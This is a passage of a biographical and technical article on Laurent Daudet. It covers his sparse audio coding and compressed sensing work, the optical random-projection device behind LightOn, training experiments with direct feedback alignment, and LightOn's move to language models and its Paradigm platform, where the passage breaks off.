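# Laurent Daudet: from acoustics research to the leadership of LightOn

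## Training, university posts and research on sound

Laurent Daudet is a French physicist who works on signal processing, the mathematics of describing and recovering sounds, images and other measurements. He studied sound for about fifteen years before co-founding LightOn, a Paris company, in 2016 with Igor Carron, Sylvain Gigan and Florent Krzakala. LightOn first built a computer that calculated with laser light and later turned to large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce it. Daudet was its chief technology officer, then co-chief executive with Carron. He left operations on 1 September 2025 to return to academic life, but kept a seat on the board.

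### Education and posts

Daudet studied physics at the École normale supérieure in Paris and took a master's degree in statistical and nonlinear physics there in 1997. This date and most of the other early ones come from the short biography at the end of *Union of MDCT Bases for Audio Coding*, by Ravelli, Richard and Daudet (2008). His first papers were about liquids rather than sound. The oldest entry in Daudet's *List of publications* (2016) is a 1995 article on the Faraday instability, the pattern of standing waves that appears on a liquid when its container shakes up and down. Two more, from 1997 and 1998, are about rings of liquid columns, which form when a liquid overflows a rim and falls in evenly spaced threads.

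He then moved to Marseille for a doctorate at the Université de Provence, which he finished in 2000 with a thesis on the representation of audio signals. Official biographies, such as the OECD's *Laurent Daudet*, call it a doctorate in applied mathematics. The 2008 biography gives the field as "mathematical modeling", which is probably closer to the wording of the degree.

Daudet went to London on a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move to another country. According to the 2008 biography, he spent 2001 and 2002 at the Centre for Digital Music of Queen Mary, University of London. But in September 2001 he gave his London address as King's College on the title page of *Transient detection and encoding using wavelet coefficient trees* (Daudet, Molla and Torrésani, 2001), so he seems to have started the fellowship at King's and finished it at Queen Mary.

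In 2002 he became an assistant professor (translated as "associate professor" in later biographies) at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris and joined its musical acoustics laboratory. He obtained his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, there in 2008 with a dissertation on sparse representations of musical sounds.

Daudet then took a chair of physics at Université Paris Diderot, now part of Université Paris Cité, sometime between 2008 and October 2012. He was still at Pierre et Marie Curie in 2008, and the Audio Engineering Society listed him under Paris Diderot in the programme for its October 2012 convention in San Francisco (AES, 2012). His official biographies do not give a more precise date. His laboratory in this period was the Institut Langevin, formed on 1 January 2009 by the merger of an acoustics laboratory and an optics laboratory,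 so his colleagues now included specialists in light. A committee from AERES, then the French agency for evaluating research, thought the combination was probably unique in the world (AERES, 2012).

The remaining honours and visits have no published dates. Daudet was a fellow of the Institut Universitaire de France, which gives selected professors more time for research; LightOn's *Our Team* lists him as a "former fellow". He spoke at the institute's colloquium in Toulouse in April 2013, and the AERES committee counted one unnamed member of it among the Institut Langevin's professors in December 2012, so he may well have been a fellow around then. He was also a visiting senior lecturer at Queen Mary in London, a visiting professor at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo and a visiting scholar at Stanford. SC19's conference biography *Laurent Daudet*, from 2019, lists the London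 and Tokyo posts but not Stanford, while the Prairie Institute's *DAUDET Laurent*, from about 2023, lists all three. The Stanford visit may have taken place between the two, or it may have been left out of the first. He was already on leave from his chair by 2019.

### The thesis: one sound in three layers

A CD-quality recording holds 44,100 numbers per second for each channel, and an audio coder has to represent the sound with far fewer. The usual method, transform coding, rewrites a stretch of sound as a weighted sum of standard waveforms. The coder stores the large weights, or coefficients, and rounds off or drops the small ones. This works well if a few large coefficients carry nearly all the signal's energy. Such a signal has a sparse representation, which means it can be described as a sum of a few elementary waveforms chosen from a large set. *Sparse Representations in Audio and Music*,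 a 2010 overview that Daudet wrote with Plumbley, Blumensath and others, points out that MP3 and AAC both depend on this property.

Which waveforms give a sparse description depends on the sound. Local cosines, which swell and fade under a smooth window of fixed length, suit a held note. Wavelets suit a sudden event such as the stroke of a drumstick. They are short bursts that all share one shape ψ, and each is a shifted and stretched copy of it:

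ψ_jk(t) = 2^(−j/2) ψ(2^(−j) t − k)

Here j sets the scale (each step doubles the length) and k sets the position in time.

Music usually contains held notes and sudden events at the same moment. Many audio coders of the time cut the sound into segments and treated each one according to its content. In his thesis, Daudet used two families of waveforms together to describe the same stretch of sound. Daudet and Torrésani (2002), in *Hybrid representations for audiophonic signal encoding*, stress that their method needs no prior segmentation.

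1. Expand the sound in local cosines and keep the large coefficients. Their sum is the tonal layer. Subtract it from the sound.
2. Expand what is left in wavelets and keep the coefficients that belong to attacks. Their sum is the transient layer. Subtract that too.
3. Treat the remainder as noise. A listener cannot tell one second of hiss from another with the same loudness and colour, so the coder can store a statistical description and let the decoder generate fresh noise. Daudet, Guillemain and colleagues (1999), in *Low bit-rate audio coding with hybrid representations*, modelled this layer as coloured Gaussian noise, meaning random values whose energy varies with frequency.

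A small calculation shows what the second family of waveforms buys. Take 1,024 samples, about 23 milliseconds of sound. Let the note coincide exactly with one of the 1,024 cosines that span this stretch, and let the click be a single sample of height h. For the wavelets, use the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, which is flat at one level for half its length and flat at the opposite level for the other half. An exact description then takes this many coefficients:

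| Waveforms available | Steady note | Click | Note plus click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines only | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Wavelets only | nearly all 1,024 | 11 | nearly all 1,024 |
| Both | 1 | 11 | 12 |

With cosines alone, the click needs many coefficients. It contains every frequency equally, so its energy spreads over all 1,024 coefficients, none larger than about h/23, and recovering 90% of that energy takes around 600 of them. With wavelets alone, the click needs only one coefficient at each of ten scales, plus one for the overall average. These shrink quickly (h/√2, h/2, h/(2√2) and so on), and the first four hold 94% of the energy. But the note oscillates underneath every wavelet, so it needs many wavelet coefficients. Both sets are needed to represent each part of the sound with the waveforms that fit it, cosines for the note and wavelets for the click.

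Real notes drift in pitch and real attacks last longer than one sample, so no coder gets from 1,024 numbers to 12. The coder also receives the note and the click mixed together, a difficulty the example leaves out. A large wavelet coefficient might come from an attack or from a bit of tone that the first step missed. In the 2001 paper, Daudet and colleagues therefore looked at how the coefficients are arranged. In the example, the click's ten wavelet coefficients all lie at the same instant, one at each scale from the finest to the coarsest. Each wavelet has two half-length wavelets beneath it, so the whole set forms a tree, and the click occupies one branch. The paper uses this structure to define a transient as a connected tree of wavelet coefficients that are significant together.

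They tried two ways of finding such trees. The first averages the squared coefficients of each full branch and keeps the branch if the average passes a threshold, which the algorithm adjusts to the surrounding sound. The second assumes that each coefficient is in one of two hidden states, "transient" (large variance) or "other" (small variance), and estimates the states from the data under a rule that prevents gaps in a branch. On about 4,096 samples of a jazz recording, with the tonal layer removed and the settings tuned to keep about a quarter of the coefficients, both methods captured the attack fairly well. On a longer extract, the second method found the several attacks, but the middle of the remainder was not steady noise, and the three researchers concluded that the estimation needed more work. A quarter of the coefficients is a much larger share than 12 in 1,024, but with a tree the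 coder does not have to store a separate address for every coefficient it keeps.

### Choosing from a larger set

When the set contains more waveforms than the signal has samples, the same sound has infinitely many descriptions, and finding the one that uses the fewest waveforms is generally computationally intractable. Much of Daudet's work in the 2000s used a shortcut called matching pursuit. This algorithm compares the signal with every waveform in the set, scales the one that correlates best, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what remains until the remainder is small enough. It usually gives a good description rather than the best one.

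Ravelli and colleagues used it in 2008 to build a complete audio coder. They replaced the cosines and wavelets with cosines at eight window lengths, from 128 to 16,384 samples (2.9 to 370 milliseconds), so that long windows could model held notes and short windows could model attacks. On five recordings of different genres, this larger set reached the same accuracy with fewer waveforms than a single window length did. In measurements and listening tests, the coder performed significantly better than a leading transform coder at very low bitrates and about as well at high ones.

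The coder needed more bits to identify each waveform it selected, because the list was longer, and encoding was too slow for live communication. Matching pursuit also produced an audible fault on sharp attacks. In a glockenspiel recording, the algorithm selected a long waveform that matched the ringing after the stroke but began before it, adding a faint sound ahead of the stroke. Ravelli and colleagues compared each selected waveform with the original sound section by section and rejected it when the match was more than 100 times stronger in one section than in another. This removed most of the problem and made the algorithm about 5% slower. In June 2009 Daudet gave an invited talk in Montreal titled "Is sparse coding useful for coding?"

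### From storing sounds to measuring waves

The same mathematics is also used in compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from far fewer measurements than usual by using the fact that it is sparse. An audio coder starts from all the samples and throws most of the information away. If a few coefficients are enough to describe the signal, it may be possible to skip most of the measuring.

Suppose the unknown signal x has n values and the sensors deliver only m numbers, with m much smaller than n. Each number is a known weighted sum of the unknown values, so the measurements are y = Ax for a known table A. Infinitely many signals fit these data, so ordinary algebra cannot identify x. But if x = Ds, where the columns of D are the elementary waveforms and s has only a few nonzero entries, one can look for the sparsest s that satisfies y = ADs, for example with matching pursuit. The answer will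 be right only if the signal is really sparse in the chosen waveforms and different waveforms produce clearly different measurements, which is why irregular or random sensor positions often work better than a regular grid.

In acoustics the sensors are microphones, and an array of them is expensive and awkward to install. Applying compressed sensing to acoustics became a major topic for the group around Daudet, according to the Institut Langevin's web page *Compressed Sensing*. Much of this work took place within ECHANGE, a French project that the computer science institute INRIA in Rennes coordinated from 2009 to 2012. Gilles Chardon, then a doctoral student, applied compressed sensing to near-field acoustic holography, which reconstructs how a surface vibrates from the sound just in front of it. Daudet and three colleagues later presented the technique in the magazine *Pour la Science*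 as a new tool for makers of stringed instruments.

Rooms were a harder case because a room's impulse response, which is what a microphone picks up after a very short sound somewhere else in the room, changes from place to place. The standard sampling rule requires two positions per wavelength in each direction, or about 200 positions for one cubic metre at 1,000 hertz and eight times as many at 2,000. In *Compressively sampling the plenacoustic function*, Mignot, Chardon and Daudet (2011) called the number of direct measurements for a full room unreasonably large and looked for structure that would reduce it.

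Daudet and his colleagues found different structure in different parts of a room's impulse response. At low frequencies a room resonates in a limited number of modes, and each mode can be approximated by plane waves that have the same wavelength and differ only in direction. Mignot, Chardon and Daudet (2014) used this approximation in *Low Frequency Interpolation of Room Impulse Responses Using Compressed Sensing* to interpolate the response from significantly fewer measurements than uniform sampling requires. The early part of the response is sparse in time because it consists of a few separate echoes, each of which seems to come from a mirror image of the source behind a wall. In 2013, Mignot, Daudet and François Ollivier used a modified matching pursuit to locate these virtual sources without knowing the shape of the room. They could then compute the response at places where no microphone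 had stood. They tested the method in simulations and with an array of up to 120 microphones, according to their abstract on the Institut Langevin's publication page.

Later papers describe where this approach fails. Shoichi Koyama and Daudet wrote in 2017 that the simplest sparse models, which assume a few nearby sources, perform worse under strong reverberation, so they added a separate model of the reverberant sound. In 2018 Efren Fernandez-Grande and Daudet warned that sparse methods can reconstruct a sound field poorly when the field is not sparse, for instance close to a large vibrating object. Using fewer microphones therefore depends on choosing physical assumptions that suit each situation.

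The medical application was focused ultrasound for the brain. Doctors place ultrasound emitters around the head and time their waves to concentrate on one spot, but bone distorts the waves and blurs the spot. One remedy is to send test signals, observe their effect inside the head by magnetic resonance imaging, and correct the emitters accordingly. This calibration is slow because it normally takes at least as many test signals as there are emitters. In 2015, Na Liu, Daudet and four colleagues instead used a smaller number of random test signals and an optimisation step that estimates the distortion from them. On data from six human skulls, they needed up to three times fewer measurements and still restored 90% of the focusing efficiency. That saving is useful if it holds up in treatment, though the sample was small and the threefold reduction was the best case. Daudet's colleagues in optics,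 who wanted to send light through materials that scatter it, had a very similar problem.

### The publication record

By July 2016, when LightOn was at most a few months old, Daudet's own list contained 55 journal articles, 123 conference papers, two book chapters and four patents. Later biographies give more than 200 publications. Most of the journal articles concern sound, and he kept publishing on it after the company started, including a 2020 survey of loudspeaker and microphone placement.

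Daudet's acoustics research covers a wide range of subjects. He worked with Delphine Chadefaux and others to film harpists with a high-speed camera and track their movements with motion capture. Three players performing the same short excerpt each had their own repeatable arm movements, but in all of them the shoulders contributed most to producing the sound. Another group of papers models how piano tuners stretch the octaves to suit the slightly uneven overtones of the strings. Other work includes a system for playing the cylinders of mechanical organs with an optical reader and a study of how to restore faulty audio CDs. For several years he also worked with museum conservation researchers on detecting wood-boring larvae in old timber by sound, which led to a French patent in 2008. A second patent covers the processing of audio tracks before mixing, and his other two, from 2011 and 2015,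 concern light.

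## Computing with scattered light and the founding of LightOn

### From measuring paint to imaging with it

White paint is opaque because its particles deflect light thousands of times before it gets out. Laser light emerges as speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots where the deflected waves reinforce or cancel one another. Because dry paint does not move, the same input light always produces the same speckle, even though the pattern looks random. The process is also linear, meaning that two beams sent in together produce the sum of the waves that each would produce alone. A single table of complex numbers, the transmission matrix, can therefore describe how the layer transmits laser light of a given colour. The entry in row m and column n gives the change in strength and phase (timing) of a wave that travels from input point n to output point m.

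Such a table is straightforward to measure for sound, because a microphone records both the strength and the phase of a wave, but a camera records only brightness. In *Measuring the Transmission Matrix in Optics*, Popoff, Lerosey and colleagues (2009) described a way to recover the phase of light, developed at Daudet's laboratory, the Institut Langevin, and published in 2010. The last author was Sylvain Gigan, who later co-founded LightOn. The team shone a green laser through a layer of zinc oxide about 80 micrometres thick and controlled 256 segments of the beam with a spatial light modulator, a small screen that alters light pixel by pixel. They kept the rest of the beam constant as a reference. For each input pattern, they took four brightness readings, shifting the phase by a quarter turn between readings, and calculated the missing phase from the interference with the reference. Measuring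 the whole 256-by-256 table took about three minutes.

Using the table, they calculated which input would make the waves arrive in step at one chosen point behind the layer, and that point became 54 times brighter than the speckle around it. They also reversed the calculation, using the speckle behind the layer to locate one or two simulated bright spots in front of it. After some corrections, the table had the statistics of a matrix of random numbers.

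The randomness suited compressed sensing, which works very well with random measurements and which Daudet was then applying to sound. In 2011 he, Gigan and Igor Carron applied for an international patent on a "multiple scattering medium for compressive imaging". Their co-inventors were Popoff, Geoffroy Lerosey and Chardon, who had taken part in the acoustics work.

*Imaging With Nature* (Liutkus, Martina and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) demonstrated the idea with a layer of white paint 300 micrometres thick. Each camera pixel behind the paint received some light from every part of the object, so each reading was a different random sum of the whole image. The group tested the device on sparse images of 1,024 pixels and, using a version of matching pursuit, recovered them almost perfectly with far fewer than 1,024 camera pixels. The paint produced all the random sums at once, whereas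 an earlier design, the single-pixel camera, made them one after another with tiny mirrors and so needed 500 exposures for 500 measurements.

But nobody knows in advance how a given layer of paint will scatter light, so the group had to measure its transmission matrix before taking any picture. They called this calibration the main practical drawback of their method. It took less than a minute in their optical setup, though they warned that it might be harder at other wavelengths.

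### From images to calculations

To recover an image from speckle, one has to know the matrix. To scramble data, it is enough to know that the matrix is random and stays the same. Saade, Caltagirone and colleagues (2015), in *Random Projections through multiple optical scattering*, used this to drop the calibration and turn the imaging apparatus into a computer. All four future founders of LightOn signed the paper. The device carries out a random projection, the multiplication of data by a large matrix of fixed random numbers, as follows:

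1. A computer sets the data on an array of 1,920 by 1,080 microscopic mirrors, each of which is either on or off. Blocks of 4 by 4 mirrors represent 17 shades of grey. The result is the input vector x.
2. A laser illuminates the mirrors, and the reflected beam carries x as a pattern of light.
3. The beam passes through a layer of titanium dioxide, the pigment of white paint, in a few picoseconds. The scattering multiplies x by the transmission matrix H.
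4. A camera records the brightness of the speckle. Brightness is the squared size of the wave, so the output is y = |Hx|², with the square taken separately for each entry.

For example, suppose a row of H has the entries 1 + i and 2 − i, and both mirrors are on, so x = (1, 1). The waves add up to (1 + i) + (2 − i) = 3, and the camera measures 3² = 9. With only one mirror on, it would measure |1 + i|² = 2 or |2 − i|² = 5. These add up to 7, and interference between the waves adds the other 2. Another pixel, with entries 1 + i and −1 − i, would measure 0 for the same input and appear as a dark grain in the speckle.

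The interference is what makes the device useful for machine learning. In general, one reading with two real inputs is

|h₁x₁ + h₂x₂|² = |h₁|²x₁² + |h₂|²x₂² + 2 Re(h̄₁h₂) x₁x₂

where h̄₁ is the complex conjugate of h₁ and Re means the real part. The last term contains the product of the two inputs. A linear classifier, which can only weigh inputs and add them up, cannot respond to combinations of pixels in the original image. If it receives thousands of these readings instead, it can, because each contains a different random mixture of products. Random projections also have a simpler use without the squaring. When the output is shorter than the input, they compress the data while roughly preserving the distances between data points.

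A kernel makes this more exact. It is a function that scores the similarity of two data points, and a kernel classifier normally needs the score of every pair of training examples. With 60,000 examples, that means 3.6 billion scores. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had shown in the 2000s that random features can replace this table: multiply the features of two data points entry by entry, take the average, and the result approaches the kernel as the number of features grows. Ohana, Wacker and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Computations from Large-Scale Random Features Obtained by Optical Processing Units*, a group that included Daudet and Florent Krzakala, proved that the squared features of the optical device approximate

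k(x, y) = ‖x‖²‖y‖² + (x·y)²

Here y is a second data point (not the output above), ‖x‖ is the length of x, and x·y is the sum of the products of matching entries. The proof takes x and y to be vectors of length 1 at an angle θ. If u₁ is the random coefficient along x and u₂ is the one at right angles to it, the kernel is the average of |u₁|² |u₁ cos θ + u₂ sin θ|². For complex Gaussian numbers of unit variance, |u₁|⁴ averages 2, |u₁|²|u₂|² averages 1, and the cross term averages zero. This leaves 2 cos²θ + sin²θ, or 1 + cos²θ, which is 2 for identical vectors and 1 for perpendicular ones.

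In their 2015 paper, Saade and colleagues used the magnitude |Hx| instead of its square, which leads to a longer formula with elliptic integrals but a similar bell-shaped score. They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The test error was 12% for a linear classifier on the raw pixels and 1.31% for the exact kernel. With 10,000 random projections simulated on an ordinary computer, it was about 2%.

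The optical device closely matched the simulation up to about 2,000 projections, then began to deviate. Adding heavy noise to the simulation did not reproduce the deviation, so the group suspected that neighbouring camera pixels were partly duplicating each other's readings. The group acknowledged that more complex neural networks already did better on these digits. The test showed that light could do this calculation nearly as well as a computer, on a task that was easy for computers.

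### Four founders and a company

The patent application for the computing device, dated 4 February 2015, lists six inventors: the four founders, the doctoral student Alaa Saade and the postdoctoral researcher Angélique Drémeau. It belonged to three academic bodies, to the technology-transfer company of the engineering school ESPCI, and to Carron himself, who was an independent consultant.

In November 2015 PSL, a university that groups several Paris institutions, announced that the project would enter Agoranov, a Paris incubator for start-ups. PSL's release, *Entrée en incubation du projet de startup LightOn* (2015), gives each founder's speciality. Gigan worked on optics in complex materials, and his laboratory supplied the original experiments. Krzakala applied statistical physics to algorithms. Carron specialised in machine learning and had managed engineering projects at a spacecraft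 centre at Texas A&M University. Daudet's speciality was signal processing. Besides the imaging work, he was the last author of a 2015 paper with Drémeau and others on measuring a transmission matrix without a reference beam. In December 2015 he gave a keynote lecture in Hangzhou called "From computational imaging to optical computing".

Little is on record about the founding of LightOn, which took place in Paris in 2016 (*Information concerning the total number of voting rights and shares*, 2026). Daudet told the story at a workshop on 3 December 2025, but the slide on how LightOn "actually started" contains only the words "Procrastination Coffee" (*Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, Daudet, 2025). The same slides list Carron as chief executive and Gigan and Krzakala as advisers on optics and machine learning. VentureBeat identified Daudet as chief technology officer in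 December 2018.

European Research Council grants helped pay for the 2015 research. The earliest documented investment in LightOn is a seed round of $3.3 million (€2.9 million), which the company announced on 19 December 2018, according to Quantonation's *LightOn raises funding to build a new computing paradigm for AI* (2018). The venture funds Quantonation and Anorak took part. LightOn stated in its French release that it by then held an exclusive licence from PSL for the technology.

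### The optical processing unit

LightOn called its product the optical processing unit, or OPU. The first one started up in a data centre in December 2017. During 2018 selected users gained access to prototypes over the internet through a partnership with the French cloud company OVH, according to Yole Group's *Optical AI processor company raises $3.3m*. The OPU worked alongside ordinary processors, and programmers called it from Python.

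The OPU's main attraction was the size of the matrix it could use. With a million inputs and a million outputs, the transmission matrix has 10¹² complex entries. A digital computer would need eight terabytes to store them at ordinary precision, or four at half precision. A single graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI computing, typically had a few tens of gigabytes at the time. The OPU doesn't need to store the matrix in memory because the arrangement of the pigment determines its entries.

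LightOn states performance as the number of operations a digital machine would need to do the same multiplication. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021), by Charles Brossollet and colleagues at the company, gives 1,500 trillion operations per second. A million inputs, two million outputs and 340 camera frames a second produce roughly this figure if each multiplication and each addition counts as an operation. In his 2025 slides, Daudet raises the figure to 2,200 trillion, at 30 watts, and claims 200 times as many operations per watt as the Nvidia V100, a GPU from 2017.

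These are the company's own numbers, and they compare different kinds of work. A GPU can multiply by any matrix its user chooses, while the OPU always multiplies by the same random matrix, whose entries nobody can program. It therefore cannot run an ordinary trained neural network, whose matrices come from training. The large figure is relevant only to algorithms that need a random matrix, and only at sizes that a GPU handles badly.

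Ohana and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both machines the same random multiplication. The GPU, an older Nvidia P100, used less energy than the OPU up to about 18,000 dimensions. At 58,000, where the GPU ran out of memory, it used more than ten times as much as the OPU. They did not count the time and energy needed to build and load the matrix, which favoured the GPU. But the OPU accepted only on-or-off inputs, and with 100,000 features on a test of clothing images it was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a simulated OPU. LightOn and its partners also tried the device on approximate matrix calculations, privacy protection and molecular simulations. To reach a larger market, LightOn needed to find a step in training large neural networks that could use a random matrix.

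### Training networks with random feedback

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that link each layer of artificial neurons to the next, until its outputs are nearly right. The standard method, backpropagation, sends the output error back one layer at a time and multiplies it at each step by the weights it passes through. A layer cannot update until every later layer has finished. Direct feedback alignment, which Arild Nøkland proposed in 2016, sends the output error straight to each layer through a fixed random matrix. The correction signals δ for layer l are:

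- Backpropagation: δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ g′(h_l)
- Direct feedback alignment: δ_l = (B_l e) ⊙ g′(h_l)

W_{l+1} holds the weights of the next layer (the ᵀ swaps its rows and columns), e is the output error, and B_l is the random matrix. The factor g′(h_l) measures how strongly each neuron responds to a small change, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The upper formula needs δ_{l+1}, so the corrections must be computed one layer at a time. The lower one needs only e, so all the layers can be corrected simultaneously.

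Random feedback can, surprisingly, train a network because the forward weights gradually settle into a configuration in which the random signals point in a useful direction. The "alignment" in the method's name refers to this process. The method made the OPU's limitation useful to LightOn, since the one computationally demanding operation the method adds is multiplication by a fixed random matrix.

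Krzakala and three co-authors reported in *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures* (2020) that the method came close to backpropagation on several kinds of network but did less well on transformers, the type behind large language models. That same year, all four founders co-authored *Light-in-the-Loop*, a Hot Chips conference poster on training networks with the OPU. It cited GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. According to Daudet, training GPT-3 took three million GPU-hours and cost $5 million to $10 million, and LightOn wanted to know whether the OPU could speed this up.

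To find out, the company put an OPU in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer then ranked 105th in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU Announces World's First Integration of a Photonic Co-Processor in HPC*. It was a pilot with GENCI, the public company that finances France's national supercomputers, and IDRIS, the computing centre that runs Jean Zay. Carron's blog, Nuit Blanche, published the announcement on 21 December 2021 as *LightOn Photonic coprocessor integrated into European AI Supercomputer*. LightOn's website dates the same text to June 2021, probably in error. Selected researchers were to use the OPU over the following months for work on privacy, satellite images and language, among other subjects, according to TechRadar's *This powerful supercomputer can now run on light instead of electric current*.

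### The billion-parameter experiment

LightOn turned to language models in 2021 and kept the optical hardware as internal research. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures with direct feedback alignment* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2025) describes the most ambitious test of that hardware, in which they trained a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) on film dialogue. Gigan's laboratory and LightOn did the work together, and all four founders co-wrote the paper.

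The OPU handled only part of the training, while a GPU ran the network forward and calculated the output error. The team rounded each entry of the error to −1, 0 or 1 and sent the positive and negative parts through the OPU separately, because its mirrors can only be on or off. The camera measures |Hx|², but training requires Hx, so the team used an encoding that recovers Hx from brightness readings. Every block of the transformer except the last then received its random feedback and used ordinary backpropagation internally. The optical signal went directly to 330 million parameters.

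The network learned, progressing from nonsense to lines that looked like film dialogue, with a character's name in capitals at the start, but successive lines had little logical connection. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about two for backpropagation on the GPU in the same configuration, and the optical version learned somewhat more slowly per step. Backpropagation did even better with settings chosen to suit it. In his slides, Daudet sums up the result as "It trains!", followed by "modest performances" and "10x slower than GPU on LLM".

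Wang and colleagues blame the weak text mainly on the model's short context, which is the preceding text it can use. Each additional token, or word fragment, requires more optical projections, so they cut the context from the usual thousand or so tokens to 24. They attribute the slowness to the small size of the task, since the projections had about a thousand inputs and outputs and the device was built for a million.

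The OPU did better on a climate task with larger inputs and outputs. An image transformer with 134 million parameters learned to predict maps of surface temperature about as well with optical feedback as with backpropagation. A simpler network with 1.3 billion parameters did much better with optical feedback than with backpropagation, but the team had tuned the settings for the optical method, which they say partly explains the difference.

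They argue for using optical training on larger models because an optical projection takes the same few milliseconds for a small layer as for a large one, up to the limits of the device, while a GPU needs more time as layers widen. In a speed test on synthetic data, with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons each, optical training took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39. The optical method remained faster in networks of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the team expect it to save about 24% of the training time at very large sizes.

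That lead is small, and it may come more from direct feedback alignment than from the use of light. For projections of about 10,000 by 10,000, close to the limit of the GPU's memory, training with the OPU took 1.9 times as long as direct feedback alignment on the GPU alone. The ratio was 50 for projections of 1,000 by 1,000, so the OPU may well be faster beyond the memory limit, but the experiment did not test projections that large. The speed test also used simple networks and meaningless data, so it cannot show that a very large model would learn well this way.

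The number of tokens is a further obstacle for language models. Large models now train on trillions of tokens, and each token needs at least one projection. At its full-size rate of 340 projections a second, a single OPU would need about 93 years to perform one trillion projections. Smaller projections run faster and many devices could share the work, but increasing the model's size does not reduce the problem.

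The training method may be a greater limitation than the hardware. Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* that direct feedback alignment fails on deep convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and performs poorly on modern transformers. They propose a modified version to correct this. If standard direct feedback alignment cannot match backpropagation on transformers, a faster OPU would shorten training but still produce a worse model.

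## From optical hardware to language models, and from technology chief to co-chief executive

### Why GPT-3 changed the company's course

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The model was trained only to predict the next piece of text, but it could translate, summarise or answer questions when a user gave it an instruction or a few examples. Until then, a company that wanted software to sort customer emails, for instance, normally had to collect many labelled emails and train a network for that one job. In an interview with Orange, the French telecoms group whose business arm resells LightOn's software, Daudet recalled that GPT-3 convinced the founders that language models would have "a major impact on all text-based professions".

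It was also very expensive to train. The three million GPU-hours that Daudet quotes would keep 1,000 GPUs busy for about four months, and he puts the emissions at 550 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To test whether the OPU could do part of that work, LightOn's engineers first had to learn to train language models on ordinary GPUs. In doing so, Daudet writes in his 2025 slides, "we realized there was an immediate market for it". Customers would pay for the models even if they were trained without the OPU.

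Daudet has given two dates for the shift. He told Orange that the company "changed course in the summer of 2020", while his slides describe a "2021 pivot" that separated the software from the hardware. LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), the registration document that the French market regulator approved before the company's stock market listing, also places a strategic decision in 2020. Both dates may be right, because LightOn seems to have decided to work on language models in 2020 and to have made the OPU an internal research project in 2021.

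LightOn was still working on both optical hardware and language models in late 2021. In a lecture at Université Paris Cité on 3 November, probably in 2021, Daudet presented the OPU and language models together and argued that larger models would need new hardware. The notice for the lecture has no year, but it describes LightOn's PAGnol as the largest language model in French, and LightOn released a larger one in early 2022. The company announced its supercomputer test of the OPU in December 2021.

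### Models in French and Arabic

PAGnol, from May 2021, was LightOn's first French language model. "PAG" abbreviates the French for "generative pre-training", the "GP" in GPT. LightOn trained the model on the Jean Zay supercomputer with ALMAnaCH, a language research team at Inria. It had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. The company believed it was the largest model trained for French at the time.

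LightOn soon built Lyra-fr, a larger French model with 10 billion parameters, and helped design and train BLOOM, which has 176 billion. More than 1,000 researchers from 72 countries worked on BLOOM, which covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Daudet admired it as research but told Orange that it was not designed for use in companies. With groups at Oxford and Harvard, LightOn also made RITA, which generates protein sequences instead of sentences. The same method works because proteins are chains of amino acids, which biologists write as strings of letters.

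The Arabic model, Noor, came out in 2022. LightOn built it with a partner in Abu Dhabi, probably the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre. According to Daudet's slides, Noor was the world's first large language model in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of Arabic newspapers and books, and it produced the first AI-written article in that language, published in the newspaper Al-Ittihad in November 2022. Both are the company's claims, and whether Noor was the first such model depends on how big a model has to be to count as large.

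### The 40-billion-parameter model

Daudet told Orange that LightOn had "developed our own model, which has 40 billion parameters". Its training text, 500 billion words, came from Common Crawl, a public collection of billions of web pages. LightOn removed everything that was not text, then advertising, violent and adult material, and duplicates. A page that appears a thousand times on the web would otherwise count a thousand times in training, which biases the model towards whatever people copy most.

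The registration document gives a different account of the model's origin. In July 2023 the company released Alfred-40B, built on Falcon-40B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute. According to LightOn, Falcon-40B had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1,000 billion tokens, or about 500 billion words at two tokens per word. Daudet gave the same figures for "our own model", so he was probably describing Falcon or the version of it that became Alfred.

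LightOn may have helped build Falcon. It sold its model-building tools to an unnamed research institute in the Europe, Middle East and Africa region, which used them to make a model with more than 100 billion parameters. That would fit the Abu Dhabi institute, which also made a larger Falcon. But LightOn publicly credits Falcon to someone else, so "our own" is still a generous description.

LightOn's documented contribution to Alfred was the next stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. A version from November 2023 could take in up to about 8,000 tokens at once, and LightOn had trained it to answer "I don't know" more often instead of inventing something.

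In summer 2024 the company replaced the Falcon base with Llama 3, an open model from Meta that had only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 times as much text. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for Falcon, so customers could run it on much cheaper machines. The change also made LightOn dependent on an American supplier. The company warned investors that if rules or licence terms prevented it from using Llama 3, it might have to pay for a base model of its own.

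By then LightOn had developed 12 language models, by its own count. Daudet's slides also list ModernBERT among its contributions to open-source models. Models of this family turn text into numbers that a computer can compare, rather than writing text themselves. This makes them useful for searching and sorting documents, which was close to what LightOn's customers were asking for.

### How Paradigm works and how LightOn sells it

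LightOn introduced Paradigm, its platform for running language models on a customer's own infrastructure, in February 2023. The main use is to let employees question their organisation's documents. A language model has never seen a company's internal files, so Paradigm uses retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The employee asks a question in ordinary language.
2. The software searches the organisation's documents for relevant passages.
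3. It gives these passages to the language model together with the question.
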